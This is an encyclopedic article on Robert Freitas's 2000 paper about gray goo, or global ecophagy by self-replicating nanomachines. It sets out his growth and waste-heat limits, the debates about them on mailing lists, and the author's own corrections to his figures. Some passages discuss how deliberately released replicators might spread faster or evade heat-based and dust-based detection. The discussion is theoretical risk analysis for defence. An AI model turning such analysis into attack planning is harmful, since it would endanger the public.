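# Robert Freitas's 2000 paper on global ecophagy and the gray goo debate

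## The gray goo warning and why Freitas put numbers on it

Gray goo is a hypothetical disaster in which microscopic self-copying machines escape and turn the living world into more machines. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In the spring of 2000, Robert A. Freitas Jr. tried to calculate how much such machines would have to consume, how fast they could consume it and how much heat they would give off. He called his paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), a first effort because, by his account, nobody had yet assessed the risk systematically. His main finding was that waste heat would either slow the machines down or make them detectable.

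### Assemblers and replicators

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed use of molecular-size machines to build products by placing molecules in exact positions. Ordinary chemistry mostly relies on mixing molecules, which collide at random and react where they meet. Freitas (2003), in *Welcome to the Molecular Assembler website*, calls the alternative positional assembly, in which the machine holds each component in a known place and steers it along a chosen path throughout construction. In 1986 and in 2000, such machines existed only as designs.

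Drexler's central machine is the assembler, a programmable molecular machine that could build structures, including other assemblers. In his description, which Freitas and Merkle reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a box supports a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a reader moves along a tape, a polymer molecule with bumps on it, and converts the pattern of bumps into arm movements and tool changes. Conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and building material. The assembler contains about a million atoms and can place about a million atoms per second, roughly the pace of a fast enzyme.

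An assembler alone cannot copy itself. To design a replicator, a machine that can, Drexler added more arms, tape readers, chemical processors and a simple computer of about 100 million atoms. The total was less than 150 million atoms, which he raised to a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as bacteria take in good conditions.

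Drexler imagined one replicator in a bottle of chemicals. Because each copy also builds copies, the population doubles 36 times in ten hours and passes 68 billion, whereas the original working alone would make only 36 copies. In less than a day the replicators would weigh a ton. Continued doubling would take their mass past the Earth's before the end of the second day, which is impossible because the bottle would run out of chemicals long before then.

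The replicator in the bottle is no danger to a forest, because it needs ready-made chemicals, a supply of energy and a tape of instructions. Drexler's warning concerned a hardier machine that could feed itself in the open. He imagined artificial "plants", with leaves only as efficient as the solar cells of the day, that would crowd out real plants and cover the world in inedible foliage. He also imagined omnivorous "bacteria" that would blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days". Insiders already called this the gray goo problem. Drexler explained that the machines need not be gray or gooey. He took the name as a reminder that a replicator could outcompete living things and still be worth less than crabgrass. He warned against carelessness: "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." In 2004 he revised this emphasis on accidents.

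"A matter of days" is about what doubling alone gives. If one of Drexler's billion-atom machines and all its copies doubled in number every thousand seconds, they would weigh as much as all the carbon in living things after about 105 doublings, or 29 hours. Freitas estimates that carbon at 1.1 trillion tonnes. The calculation ignores the time it takes to cross an ocean, shortages of fuel or rare elements, and the heat from so much chemistry going on at once.

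As a defense, Drexler proposed "active shields," protective nanomachines that would work throughout the environment to find and destroy dangerous replicators, whether these had escaped from a laboratory or been built out of malice.

The worry is older than Drexler's book. Freitas and Merkle trace fears of runaway machine life back to writers of the 1910s, and they quote a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson expected people to build an "egg machine" within the next century. With the right program, it would grow into an industrial complex that could build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. He assumed that humans would keep control of the overall program, and he hoped the technology would end economic scarcity for rich and poor nations alike. But he warned that, in unwise hands, it offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". He didn't name a mechanism for this, but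 Drexler later supplied one, along with a size and a copying time that could be used in calculations.

### Joy's essay and the call for numbers

A magazine article by Bill Joy prompted the calculation. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, then a leading computer company, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. His essay appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, which went on sale on 13 March. The reporter John Markoff (2000), who covered it that day, put its length at 20,000 words and stressed how unusual it was for someone in the computer industry to call for such restraint.

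Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics. By robotics he mainly meant machines as intelligent as people, which he thought possible by 2030. In his view, all three fields could produce things that copy themselves, so that one could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information. He thought knowledge alone might be enough for the new technologies, so a small group or even one person could do enormous damage.

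Joy had enjoyed *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but conversations with physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy reread Drexler and now judged the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years". This was a considerable leap, because a molecule that switches a current is a long way from a machine that builds copies of itself, and further still from one that can feed on living plants.

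Bill Joy objected to Drexler's shield, an immune system for the biosphere, because it could develop a kind of autoimmune disease and attack what it was meant to protect. He instead proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical arms. He conceded that enforcing a ban on commercial technologies would require inspection on an unprecedented scale.

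Joy gave few figures to support such a large demand. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Neither estimate was based on an analysis of replicators. On gray goo itself, Joy relied on Drexler's paragraphs and added that such an ending "could stem from a simple laboratory accident".

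Joy also described how calculations had eased a similar fear, though nobody had made comparable ones for gray goo. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation reduced the estimated chance to three in a million, and Teller later said he could dismiss the possibility altogether.

Freitas set out to put numbers on the gray goo warning, and his paper cites Joy's essay in its first sentence. It then quotes Drexler's warning at length, but mistakenly includes Joy's sentence about the laboratory accident as though Drexler had written it. The mistake matters somewhat to the argument, because Freitas himself held that replicators able to consume the biosphere were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident".

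### Who Freitas was, and who read the drafts

Freitas had degrees in physics, psychology and law. According to the Foresight Institute's biographical page, *Robert A. Freitas Jr.*, he had co-edited a 1980 NASA study of self-replicating factories in space, and he worked from 2000 to 2004 at Zyvex, a Texas company whose stated goal was to build limited assemblers. He later became a senior research fellow at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. The paper takes its growth equation from the NASA study and its estimate of the smallest possible replicator from *Nanomedicine*, his technical study of medical nanorobots, whose first volume came out in 1999. Freitas knew the subject as well as anyone, and he earned his living in a field that Joy wanted to restrict.

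Drexler had started the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology, so it was the obvious body to answer Joy. Robert Bradbury, a member of the Foresight circle who prepared the web version of Freitas's paper, recalled in a mailing-list message of 14 May that Freitas had pushed the institute to hold back "until there were some numbers" on which to base a discussion (Bradbury 2000, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*). Some individuals had already replied, including Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher and later Freitas's co-author, who answered Joy at a Stanford symposium on 1 April.

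The Foresight Institute circulated the paper online and invited comments. It asked people coming to its next Gathering to read or at least skim the paper beforehand, because they would be discussing the safety and regulation of replicators there.

Freitas thanked ten people for comments on drafts, including Bradbury and Merkle; James Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex; Chris Phoenix, who would write with Drexler on the same danger in 2004; J. Storrs Hall, another nanotechnology researcher; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence. The group was knowledgeable and fairly friendly, and two of them were from Freitas's own company. The paper is dated April 2000 but cites private messages from Hall and Bradbury of 6 and 8 May, so Freitas was still revising it then. According to Bradbury, several other readers pressed for more discussion of strategy. He later wondered whether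 that had been wise in a paper that was already getting long.

Public criticism began by 13 May with a message titled *Freitas on Gray Goo*, written by someone Bradbury calls Hal. Hal thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had relied on generalities. He also suspected that Foresight had made a political decision to play down gray goo and that the paper fitted that decision. Bradbury doubted this, though he admitted that he had not been part of the institute's internal discussions.

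Hal first complained about the paper's terminology. Freitas had renamed the scenario "global ecophagy", from the Greek for "house" (the root of "ecology") and "eat". He called the machines "biovorous", meaning able to use living matter as raw material and fuel, and contrasted "nanomass", the total mass of replicators, with "biomass", the total mass of living things. Hal found the title needlessly opaque and thought the jargon was there for political effect. Bradbury answered that Freitas had written like this for more than twenty years.

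Freitas's only stated reason for changing the name was that "global ecophagy" was perhaps the more proper term. The new name also has a practical advantage. It refers to a process, which has a speed, a fuel and a quantity of waste, whereas "gray goo" describes only what is left at the end, and Drexler himself admitted that it describes this badly.

### Why the machines would eat living things

Freitas argued that a replicator able to use any matter on Earth would consume the thin layer of life on the surface rather than the whole planet, because living matter would supply carbon and energy.

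The machines designed by Drexler and his followers consist largely of diamondoid, a family of stiff, diamond-like materials rich in carbon. Living matter is about 23 percent carbon by weight, if the human body is a fair sample, while the rocks of the Earth's crust are about 0.03 percent carbon. Freitas called this a thousandfold difference, though his figures give about 700. The elements needed for machines of other materials are more common in the crust than in living matter. A sapphire machine, for example, would need aluminum, which makes up about 8 percent of the crust but only a tenth of a part per million of the human body, so living things would be a poor source of material for it.

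Living things hold only a small part of the Earth's carbon, so carbon alone does not settle the question. The quantities below are Freitas's estimates, and the notes on fuel are based on ordinary chemistry.

| Where the carbon is | Trillion tonnes of carbon | Value as fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Living things | 1.1 | Burns in air, at the surface |
| Atmosphere | 0.52 | Almost none; nearly all of it is carbon dioxide |
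| Carbon dioxide dissolved in the sea | 38 | None |
| Methane under the seabed | 10–20 | Good, but far from the air |
| Coal | 10–20 | Good, but mostly underground |
| Petroleum | 0.1–0.3 | Good, but underground |
| Carbonate rock | about 10,000 | None |

Nanomachines could not consume the Earth's rock because too little energy is available underground. Freitas estimated that natural radioactivity in the crust releases at most about a quarter of a millionth of a watt per cubic meter. The nanomachine designs of the time needed at least 100,000 watts per cubic meter to do anything useful, nearly 400 billion times as much. Freitas used the average density of the whole planet for crustal rock, which roughly doubles his radioactivity estimate, but the gap is too wide for this to matter. The Earth's internal heat adds only a few millionths of a watt per cubic meter, and sunlight does not reach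 below the surface.

Some life does exist deep underground. Freitas mentioned bacteria in the Antrim Shale, a gas-bearing rock in Michigan, that produce 12 million cubic meters of methane a day from the remains of algae 370 million years old. Replicators might tap such sources too, but he expected the lack of oxygen to keep their growth small.

Conditions are very different on the surface, where an average square meter of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter, containing about 100 megajoules of recoverable chemical energy. Bright midday sunlight delivers at most a tenth of that energy in an eight-hour day. Oxygen would not run short either, since burning a mass of sugar equal to the entire biosphere would use only half a percent of the atmosphere's supply. A machine that eats plants therefore gets both building material and fuel from them. Freitas compared living things to a valuable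 ore for such a machine.

Living matter is a difficult raw material for a replicator because a machine that can digest wood, beetles and soil bacteria has to handle an enormous range of molecules. Freitas therefore thought the highest near-term risk might come from much simpler replicators that lived on a single uniform, energy-rich material. His example was tire rubber together with the tar in asphalt, since traffic would carry the machines from road to road. He estimated that the world's road asphalt weighs about 0.6 percent as much as all living things, and he thought regular monitoring and decontamination might be enough to control such replicators.

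In the full scenario, the carbon supply also limits how many replicators could be built. The biosphere's 1.1 trillion tonnes of carbon, at 23 percent of its mass, implies a total mass of about 5 trillion tonnes. Diamondoid replicators could at most turn that carbon into copies of themselves, leaving the rest as lifeless sludge. They might convert even less, because diamond holds about five times as much chemical energy as the same volume of vegetable protein, and ten to twelve times as much as wood. The machines would have to burn part of what they consumed to build with the remainder, releasing the burned carbon into the air as carbon dioxide.

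## How fast replicators could spread, and how waste heat slows them

Freitas first worked out how fast replicators could consume the biosphere if nothing slowed them, then considered each obstacle in turn. He found that distance, scarce elements and regrowth were fairly weak limits on a well-designed machine, and he considered waste heat the most important limit.

### Growth without obstacles

A population that keeps doubling grows exponentially, and Freitas wrote its mass as

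M = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, t is the elapsed time and τ is the replication time, the time needed for one cycle of copying. His smallest replicator weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. The carbon in living things would allow a final mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, or 7 × 10³² times as much. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 76, so the whole conversion takes 76 replication times. At 100 seconds each, that is 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

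The formula slightly overestimates how fast the machines replicate, because it assumes that each part of a half-built copy starts work at once. Freitas expected that in most designs, a machine would finish a copy before switching it on. In that case, the mass doubles once per cycle, and the conversion takes 109 doublings, or about three hours.

The 100-second replication time comes from Freitas's (1999) sketch, in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, of an assembler with two robot arms and a computer about as capable as the earliest microprocessors. It contains roughly 100 million atoms and places about a million atoms a second. But like Drexler's replicator in the bottle, it needs ready-made chemicals and could not digest plant matter. Freitas found it hard to imagine an omnivorous replicator much simpler than this one, so 100 seconds is closer to a lower bound than to a forecast.

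Freitas also considered a replication time of one second, with arms moving a hundred times faster. At that rate, replicators would consume the biosphere in 76 seconds. He thought this was probably unachievable, because fast arms generate much more heat and hot machinery makes more mistakes. A molecular force sensor that misreads 0.2 percent of the time at 300 kelvins (27°C) would do so 16 percent of the time at 1,000 kelvins.

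Exponential growth also requires that every machine has food within reach. Michael Lorrey raised this problem in May 2000 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Machines in the middle of a colony would have only their neighbors to eat, so only those at the edge could keep copying. Freitas had allowed for this in one sentence, which says that a population that feeds only at its perimeter grows as a power of time, much more slowly than exponentially. Starting many small colonies eases the problem and shortens the distance each one has to cover.

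### Distance, scarce elements and regrowth

Freitas assumed that drifting replicators would travel at about 10 meters a second, roughly the average wind speed. After an escape from one laboratory, they would have to travel 20,000 kilometers to reach the far side of the planet, which takes about 30 days. A planned release could start from many evenly spaced sites, and Freitas pictured aircraft scattering the machines like wartime leaflets. The time falls with the square root of the number of sites. A million sites would be about 20 kilometers apart, and the replicators could cover that distance in 40 minutes. With a hundred million sites, they would need about 200 seconds.

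A shortage of certain elements could slow replication. The component designs Freitas examined contain between 3.65 and 7.98 percent sulfur by weight, while the human body contains about 0.2 percent. A replicator might have to process 41 kilograms of living matter to get enough sulfur for one kilogram of machine, and Freitas assumed that its replication time would rise in the same proportion. At 4,100 seconds a cycle, the two-hour conversion would take about three and a half days. A shortage would also limit the machines' final mass, but Freitas did not calculate that limit. If living things were the only source of sulfur, the machines could weigh at most about 2 to 5 percent of the biomass. Soil could supply more sulfur, though, and a designer could choose parts that need less.

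Regrowth matters only if the replicators are very slow, and it would do little against a population that consumes the world's biomass in hours or months. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of that biomass each year to outpace its recovery. He based the upper figure on total annual plant growth and the lower one on the carbon that land and sea absorb from the air. The lower figure is doubtful because he counted all of that carbon as new living matter. According to the French climate laboratory LSCE's *Living biomass makes little contribution to increasing the terrestrial carbon sink*, land ecosystems took up about 35 billion tonnes of extra carbon between 1992 and 2019, but living biomass gained only about 2 billion, give or take 7 billion.

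### The heat limit

A planet at a steady temperature radiates as much energy as it receives. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Freitas could write

P_sun + P_replicators = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here R is the Earth's radius, σ is a physical constant and ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. Freitas used 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts for sunlight and 0.97 for the emissivity. Without replicators, the balance gives a temperature of 281 kelvins, or about 8°C. At 285 kelvins, the Earth radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than sunlight supplies. Replicators can therefore give off at most that much heat, about 19 watts per square meter, without warming the planet by more than 4°C.

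The last doubling builds half of all the machines, so Freitas used it to set the pace. If it releases an amount of heat E_half, the shortest time it can take at a given temperature is

t_last = E_half / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P_sun)

The heat replicators produce depends on their energy dissipation, the waste heat released for each kilogram built. Freitas took his main figure, 100 megajoules per kilogram (MJ/kg), from Drexler's estimate for carbon-rich materials made by ordinary irreversible chemistry with no attempt to save energy. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ/kg was possible in theory if nearly every step could run almost reversibly, but nobody had a design that could do this.

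The table gives Freitas's shortest times for the last doubling, converted from seconds.

| Average temperature of the Earth | 0.1 MJ/kg | 1 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |
| 300 K (27°C) | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 320 K (47°C) | 1 hour | 11 hours | 5 days | 7 weeks |
| 373 K (100°C) | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

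Freitas calculated for temperatures up to 5,000 kelvins, but the biomass that replicators consume would break down at lower temperatures than a diamond-like machine would. Water boils at 373 kelvins, glucose caramelizes at 433, and wood can catch fire at around 500.

Freitas's worked example has a replication time of 100 seconds, an energy dissipation of 100 MJ/kg and a ceiling of 300 kelvins, so each kilogram of replicators gives off a million watts of heat. The population reaches the heat limit in under two hours, at about 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms. That is 0.001 percent of the biomass, which leaves about 17 doublings before the replicators have converted all of it. Total heat output cannot rise after that point, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Together, the remaining doublings take about twice as long as the last one (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), or about seven months.

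The paper's abstract uses the lower ceiling of 285 kelvins. Freitas judged that 4°C of warming was near the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring, and he estimated that complete conversion would take about 20 months. Faster replicators would produce more heat, so monitoring would detect them sooner.

### Checking the heat figures

The calculations in this section are checks on the paper, not Freitas's results. Of the two headline times, seven months covers the whole heat-limited phase at 300 kelvins, but 20 months covers only the last doubling at 285 kelvins. By Freitas's rule, the whole phase at 285 kelvins should last more than three years.

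A larger error has the opposite effect and makes the time too long. The table's 100 MJ/kg column is right only if the last doubling releases 5 × 10²³ joules, which is 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. But Freitas defines energy dissipation per kilogram of finished product, and carbon limits the product to 23 percent of the biomass. The last doubling builds half of that product, which releases about 6 × 10²² joules and shortens the 20 months to about 10 weeks. With Freitas's doubling rule, the whole heat-limited phase takes about 20 weeks.

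Freitas's definition of E_half might have explained the choice, but it is missing a symbol. Both his own website's version of *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* and the Foresight Institute's copy have a gap between "E_half" and the product of energy dissipation and total biomass. The same gap appears where he caps the replicators' mass at 23 percent of the biomass, and there the missing symbol must mean "less than or equal to". If that sign belongs in both places, he meant the larger energy as an upper bound, and the times in the table would be upper bounds too, although he labels them minimums.

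The available fuel provides an independent check on the table. Freitas calculated elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, and his figure for the recoverable energy in living matter implies half that. The table therefore requires five to ten times as much heat as the fuel contains. Solar power would not make up the difference, because the balance already counts all sunlight as heat. If the replicators burned everything and released the heat at the rate that gives 4°C of warming, they would run out of fuel in two to four months, which is much closer to the corrected 20 weeks than to 20 months.

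The biosphere is also probably smaller than Freitas thought. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of Freitas's 1.1 trillion. Even the top of their range, 1.7 times the central estimate, is below his figure. About 15 percent of the total is deep underground, where surface replicators would not reach it. The lower estimate is due more to better measurement than to a real loss of biomass, since the Weizmann Institute's *Living biomass stocks* reports little change in the global total over roughly the past 30 years. With half as much biomass to consume, an exponentially growing population would finish only one doubling sooner, but any time limited by waste heat would be halved, so the 10 weeks would become five.

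Freitas also noted that a more realistic emissivity of 0.69 would lengthen the last doubling by about 40 percent, but this is true only at very high temperatures. At 0.69, his formula puts the Earth at 306 kelvins even with no replicators, so it gives no answer for the 285 and 300 kelvin cases. This happens because he assumed the planet absorbs all incoming sunlight, when it actually reflects about 30 percent.

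The balance also applies only once the planet has finished warming, which takes time. Freitas calculated that if the heat from burning the biosphere spread evenly through the oceans and the land, it would warm them by only about a hundredth of a degree. But he argued that it would not spread evenly, because the machines would sit on their food and a layer of still air around the leaves would hold the heat in. If all the heat stayed in the machines and the living matter, it would warm them by about 5,000 degrees. This is a good argument that fast replicators would cook what they were eating, but it also means that the planet's average temperature is a poor guide to when that would happen.

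### The dispute over efficiency

The programmer Hal Finney accepted most of Freitas's numbers but disputed the assumptions behind them. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* he called the 20-month case absurd because it requires replicators to spread slowly to avoid detection and the public not to notice the biosphere disappearing. He imagined someone reporting the loss of New York and being told this was impossible because the global temperature had not risen by more than four degrees.

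Freitas was right that people could detect the replicators without measuring temperature. Under a fixed limit on waste heat, the replicators would build at a constant rate. In the seven-month case, they would consume about 0.4 percent of all living matter every day, and the first percent would be gone in two or three days. People would see the destruction and raise the alarm, but the disaster would be well under way for most of the seven months.

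Bradbury agreed with the 20-month figure and answered that the paper was only meant to set general limits. He thought that defenses prepared in advance could be deployed in days or weeks, so it hardly mattered whether the warning was 7 months or 20, and that without such defenses the extra time would not help. He said that on first reading he had found 20 months "much too fast" and concluded that everyone was doomed, but changed his mind after considering how defenders might respond.

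Finney's more damaging objection was that Drexler's estimate of 100 MJ/kg was for systems whose designers did not care about waste heat, whereas the designer of a stealthy replicator would care a great deal. Finney proposed 10 MJ/kg, which cuts the seven months to about three weeks. He thought this only modestly better than plants, for which Freitas gave 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. Both sides of that comparison are shaky. Glucose holds about 40 MJ per kilogram of carbon, so Freitas's figure seems to be the energy plants store rather than the heat they waste.

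Bacteria are a better benchmark. Freitas and Merkle later calculated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* uses about 48 MJ per kilogram of new cells, and that their own first-generation assembler design would use between 3,800 and 15,000 MJ/kg. In 1999, Freitas had estimated that just joining ready-made diamondoid parts into larger structures would probably take about 13 MJ/kg. Finney's 10 MJ/kg would therefore be hard to reach for a machine that also has to digest wood.

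Bradbury had argued for this distinction when he reviewed a draft of the paper. Reversible chemistry saves energy by going slowly, and he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast. In a later message, he said that machines much more efficient than plants would have to run more slowly.

But a replicator that wastes little heat could spread quickly even if it copied itself slowly. According to the table, at 0.1 MJ/kg the last doubling could take three hours without heating the Earth past 300 kelvins. If every copy took nearly that long, a hundred times Freitas's 100 seconds, the machine would still complete its 109 doublings in under two weeks. For the doublings to take seven months, each copy would have to take about two days.

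The strength of Bradbury's point depends on how steeply speed falls as efficiency rises. Suppose, for illustration, that waste heat per kilogram falls in proportion to speed. At Drexler's 0.1 MJ/kg, each copy would then take 100,000 seconds and the whole process about four months, which is a real delay. At Finney's 10 MJ/kg, each copy would take 1,000 seconds, adding only about a day to his three weeks. The fastest compromise, around 2 MJ/kg, would finish in about a week and a half. Bradbury therefore had a good reply to the theoretical optimum but a much weaker one to Finney's modest improvement, unless, as he was fairly sure, early machines could not achieve even that.

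Finney wrote again on 14 May, describing replicators that would keep growing past the heat limit until their surroundings boiled. Billions of seeds would start growing at once, and he calculated that their power output would need only six or seven doublings to go from warming the Earth by 4°C to bringing it to 100°C. Bradbury replied that deserts, the Arctic and the oceans lack the food or energy for uniform growth, so the machines would form local hot spots that existing sensors could find and weapons could destroy. Finney answered that billions of hot spots could still form where growth was possible, and that the crucial interval was ten minutes. Eugene Leitl added that hot spots might be out of a sensor's line of sight, and that the machines might spread quietly before they began to feed on a large scale.

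Finney's ten minutes is the time needed to reach a certain power. Bringing living matter to the boil at that power would take about an hour, even if all the heat stayed in it. Boiling the whole atmosphere would take more than four times the energy in the biosphere, so that part of his scenario fails. But the biosphere has enough energy to bring the vegetation to the boil, since heating every living thing to 100°C would take only about 1 to 3 percent of that energy.

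Peter McCluskey raised the same weakness in a different way on 19 May, on a separate mailing list called Polymath. He suggested that a replicator could turn a tenth of the local biomass into copies and store the rest, cut into pieces, in a "stomach" for later. The destruction would then spread about ten times faster than the heat limit seems to allow. With the corrected figures, it would spread only a little over twice as fast, because carbon already limits the machines to 23 percent of the biomass. But McCluskey saw no reason to think that a tenth was the most dangerous fraction. Freitas had calculated the heat from consuming the biosphere, and killing it could produce far less. McCluskey wanted the limit recalculated from the least energy needed to build a replicator that could kill a given mass of living things, plus the energy used in the killing.

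## Replicators in sea, air and rock, deliberate attack, and the proposed defenses

The heat limit applies to machines that eat living things. Freitas also considered machines that would first multiply on other material, in the sea, in the air or on bare rock, and machines built only to kill. He thought people who prepared could detect all of them early, and defenders with equally advanced technology could stop them. The airborne machines challenge this view most because they would give the least warning.

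### Gray plankton and gray lichens

"Gray plankton" would multiply on the seabed and then come ashore to feed. The methane under the seabed and the carbon dioxide in seawater hold more than 40 times as much carbon as all living things, but provide little energy. Reacting the two releases about 0.5 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, while Freitas expected a typical replicator to waste 100 megajoules for each kilogram it builds. The machines would therefore need oxygen from the surface, which he imagined them carrying down in tiny pressurized tanks. He did not estimate how long the process would take.

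Freitas expected the machines' heat to reveal them. Instruments of the time could detect a 1°C change across 100 meters of water near the seabed. If heat moved through the water only by conduction, 0.005 watts per square meter would maintain that difference. Replicators that copied themselves every 1,000 seconds would give off this much heat across the whole seabed once their total mass reached about 20 million kilograms, less than a billionth of the carbon available to them.

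This threshold is almost certainly too low. By Freitas's own figure, 0.05 watts of heat from the Earth's interior already passes through each square meter of the surface, ten times the signal he wanted to detect. Conduction alone would turn that heat into a 10°C difference, which the deep sea does not show because moving water carries the heat away. If mixing raised the threshold a thousandfold, the machines would still have used less than a millionth of the carbon when instruments detected them. But a millionth is only about 20 doublings from the whole, or about six hours at 1,000 seconds each, so the real protection is that hauling down oxygen is slow.

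Defenders could also sample the seabed for the machines themselves. Freitas estimated that with 20 million kilograms of replicators, the bottom millimeter of water would hold about as many of them as natural cells of similar size. If the machines drifted upward between replications, natural cells would vastly outnumber them.

"Gray lichens" would live on rock and build themselves from silicon, aluminum, iron, titanium and oxygen. They would have plenty of material but little fuel, because most rock has already reacted with all the oxygen it can, so they would depend on sunlight. Freitas supposed that they covered all the land and captured 30 percent of strong visible light for eight hours a day, which would let them build 60 million kilograms of machinery a second. After about 2.6 years they would weigh as much as all life on land and would have used up roughly the top centimeter of the ground.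 He expected regular soil sampling to find them early, because they would not look like rock grains or microbes.

The 2.6-year figure is a poor measure of the danger, because machines that capture the sunlight over all the land leave none for plants. A layer of machines one micron (a thousandth of a millimeter) in radius would cover the land at about a ten-thousandth of the mass Freitas used for that figure. He noted elsewhere that a fine gray dust on everything would be easy to see, which is a better reason for confidence than the 2.6 years.

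### Gray dust

"Gray dust" replicators would float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. Freitas called them aerovores, a word he got from J. Storrs Hall. Most of the component designs he examined need silicon, sulfur or phosphorus, which are very scarce in air, but one is more than 91 percent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. He thought a replicator made almost entirely of those four elements would be very difficult to build but possible in theory.

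Small aerovores copy themselves faster than large ones because they have more surface to catch light for each unit of mass, but ultraviolet radiation limits how small they can be. The smallest replicator Freitas thought possible has a radius of 59 nanometers (billionths of a meter), and sunlight would soon destroy it. He added a graphite shield thick enough to protect a machine for roughly 64 replication times, which is how long one aerovore's descendants would need to fill the sky. The shielded machine has a radius of 275 nanometers and takes about 2,750 seconds to copy itself.

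Freitas defined full opacity as the point at which the machines' combined cross-section equals the Earth's surface area. The time to reach a fraction f of it is

t = τ ln(4f R_Earth² / R²)

where R is the radius of one machine. Starting from a single aerovore, the population reaches 1 percent after 1.85 days and 100 percent after 2.0 days. Instruments in 2000 could detect a 1 percent change in sunlight, so defenders who relied on them would have about 3.5 hours. By then the machines would weigh 370 million tonnes. Spread through the whole atmosphere, that is 0.085 milligrams per cubic meter, a little more than the usual dust in a Western industrial city.

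Exponential growth stops there because the machines have run out of sunlight. An extra aerovore can only shade another one, so the population builds the same mass in every cycle. Freitas called this the opacity brake. At that steady rate, the aerovores would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Growth would slow more gradually than his formula implies, because randomly scattered particles overlap. At his "100 percent", they would block about 63 percent of direct sunlight.

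The formula also doesn't account for travel or nighttime. For machines that drift on the wind, a two-day blackout would require something like thousands of release points, so it would have to be a planned attack.

### Carbon dioxide or sunlight

Freitas calculated the replication time separately from the supply of carbon and from the supply of light. For a machine with a radius of one micron, both calculations gave, by coincidence, roughly 10,000 seconds or more.

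Freitas listed carbon dioxide as 0.0099 percent of the air in his carbon calculation, although elsewhere he gave it as 362 parts per million, or 0.0362 percent. The smaller number is the larger one multiplied by 12/44, carbon's share of the molecule's weight. The label is wrong, but the number is right for this calculation, because Freitas multiplied it by the weight of the whole molecule when only the carbon counts.

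The real error is a factor of a thousand, because Freitas's formula gives about 12 seconds with his own inputs, not the 12,300 he printed. Sunlight therefore limits how fast the machine he described can replicate, and neither the odd percentage nor this error changes the result much. Both would matter for a more efficient machine. Under the printed limit, a 275-nanometer aerovore could never copy itself in much less than an hour, however little energy it used, while the corrected limit is about three seconds.

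A better-designed aerovore could thus be much faster than Freitas's. He assumed its solar collectors were 10 percent efficient, but assumed 30 percent for the gray lichens and the defenders' machines. He also kept the waste heat at 100 MJ/kg, a figure Finney had disputed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the radiation shield because Freitas had assumed that a single broken chemical bond disables a machine. Yudkowsky agreed that this assumption is cautious when trying to prove that nanomachines can work, but pointed out that it is incautious when estimating how fast an enemy's machines could multiply. He suggested trying 1,000 broken bonds, 10,000 or even more. Solving Freitas's equation for 10,000 gives a radius of about 169 nanometers, so the effect is in the direction Yudkowsky expected, but modest.

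Dust monitors might give an earlier warning than dimming sunlight. Monitors in computer-chip factories could already detect concentrations of about ten particles per cubic meter. Freitas thought that more discriminating monitors might detect aerovores at less than a hundred-millionth of full opacity, or about five machines per cubic meter. Quiet country air holds up to 20 million dust particles per cubic meter, so a monitor would have to distinguish each machine from up to about four million dust particles.

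The table shows how much warning each method would give before full opacity. Each row after the first changes one assumption. All figures except the first row's replication time and 3.5 hours are check calculations using Freitas's equations.

| Assumption | Replication time | Warning from 1% dimming | Warning from dust monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's aerovore | 2,750 s | 3.5 hours | 14 hours |
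| Survives 10,000 broken bonds | 1,700 s | 2.2 hours | 9 hours |
| Collectors 30% efficient | 920 s | 70 minutes | 5 hours |
| Waste heat of 10 MJ/kg | 275 s | 21 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| Weak sunlight (100 W/m²) | 14,700 s | 19 hours | 3 days |

### A net around the Earth

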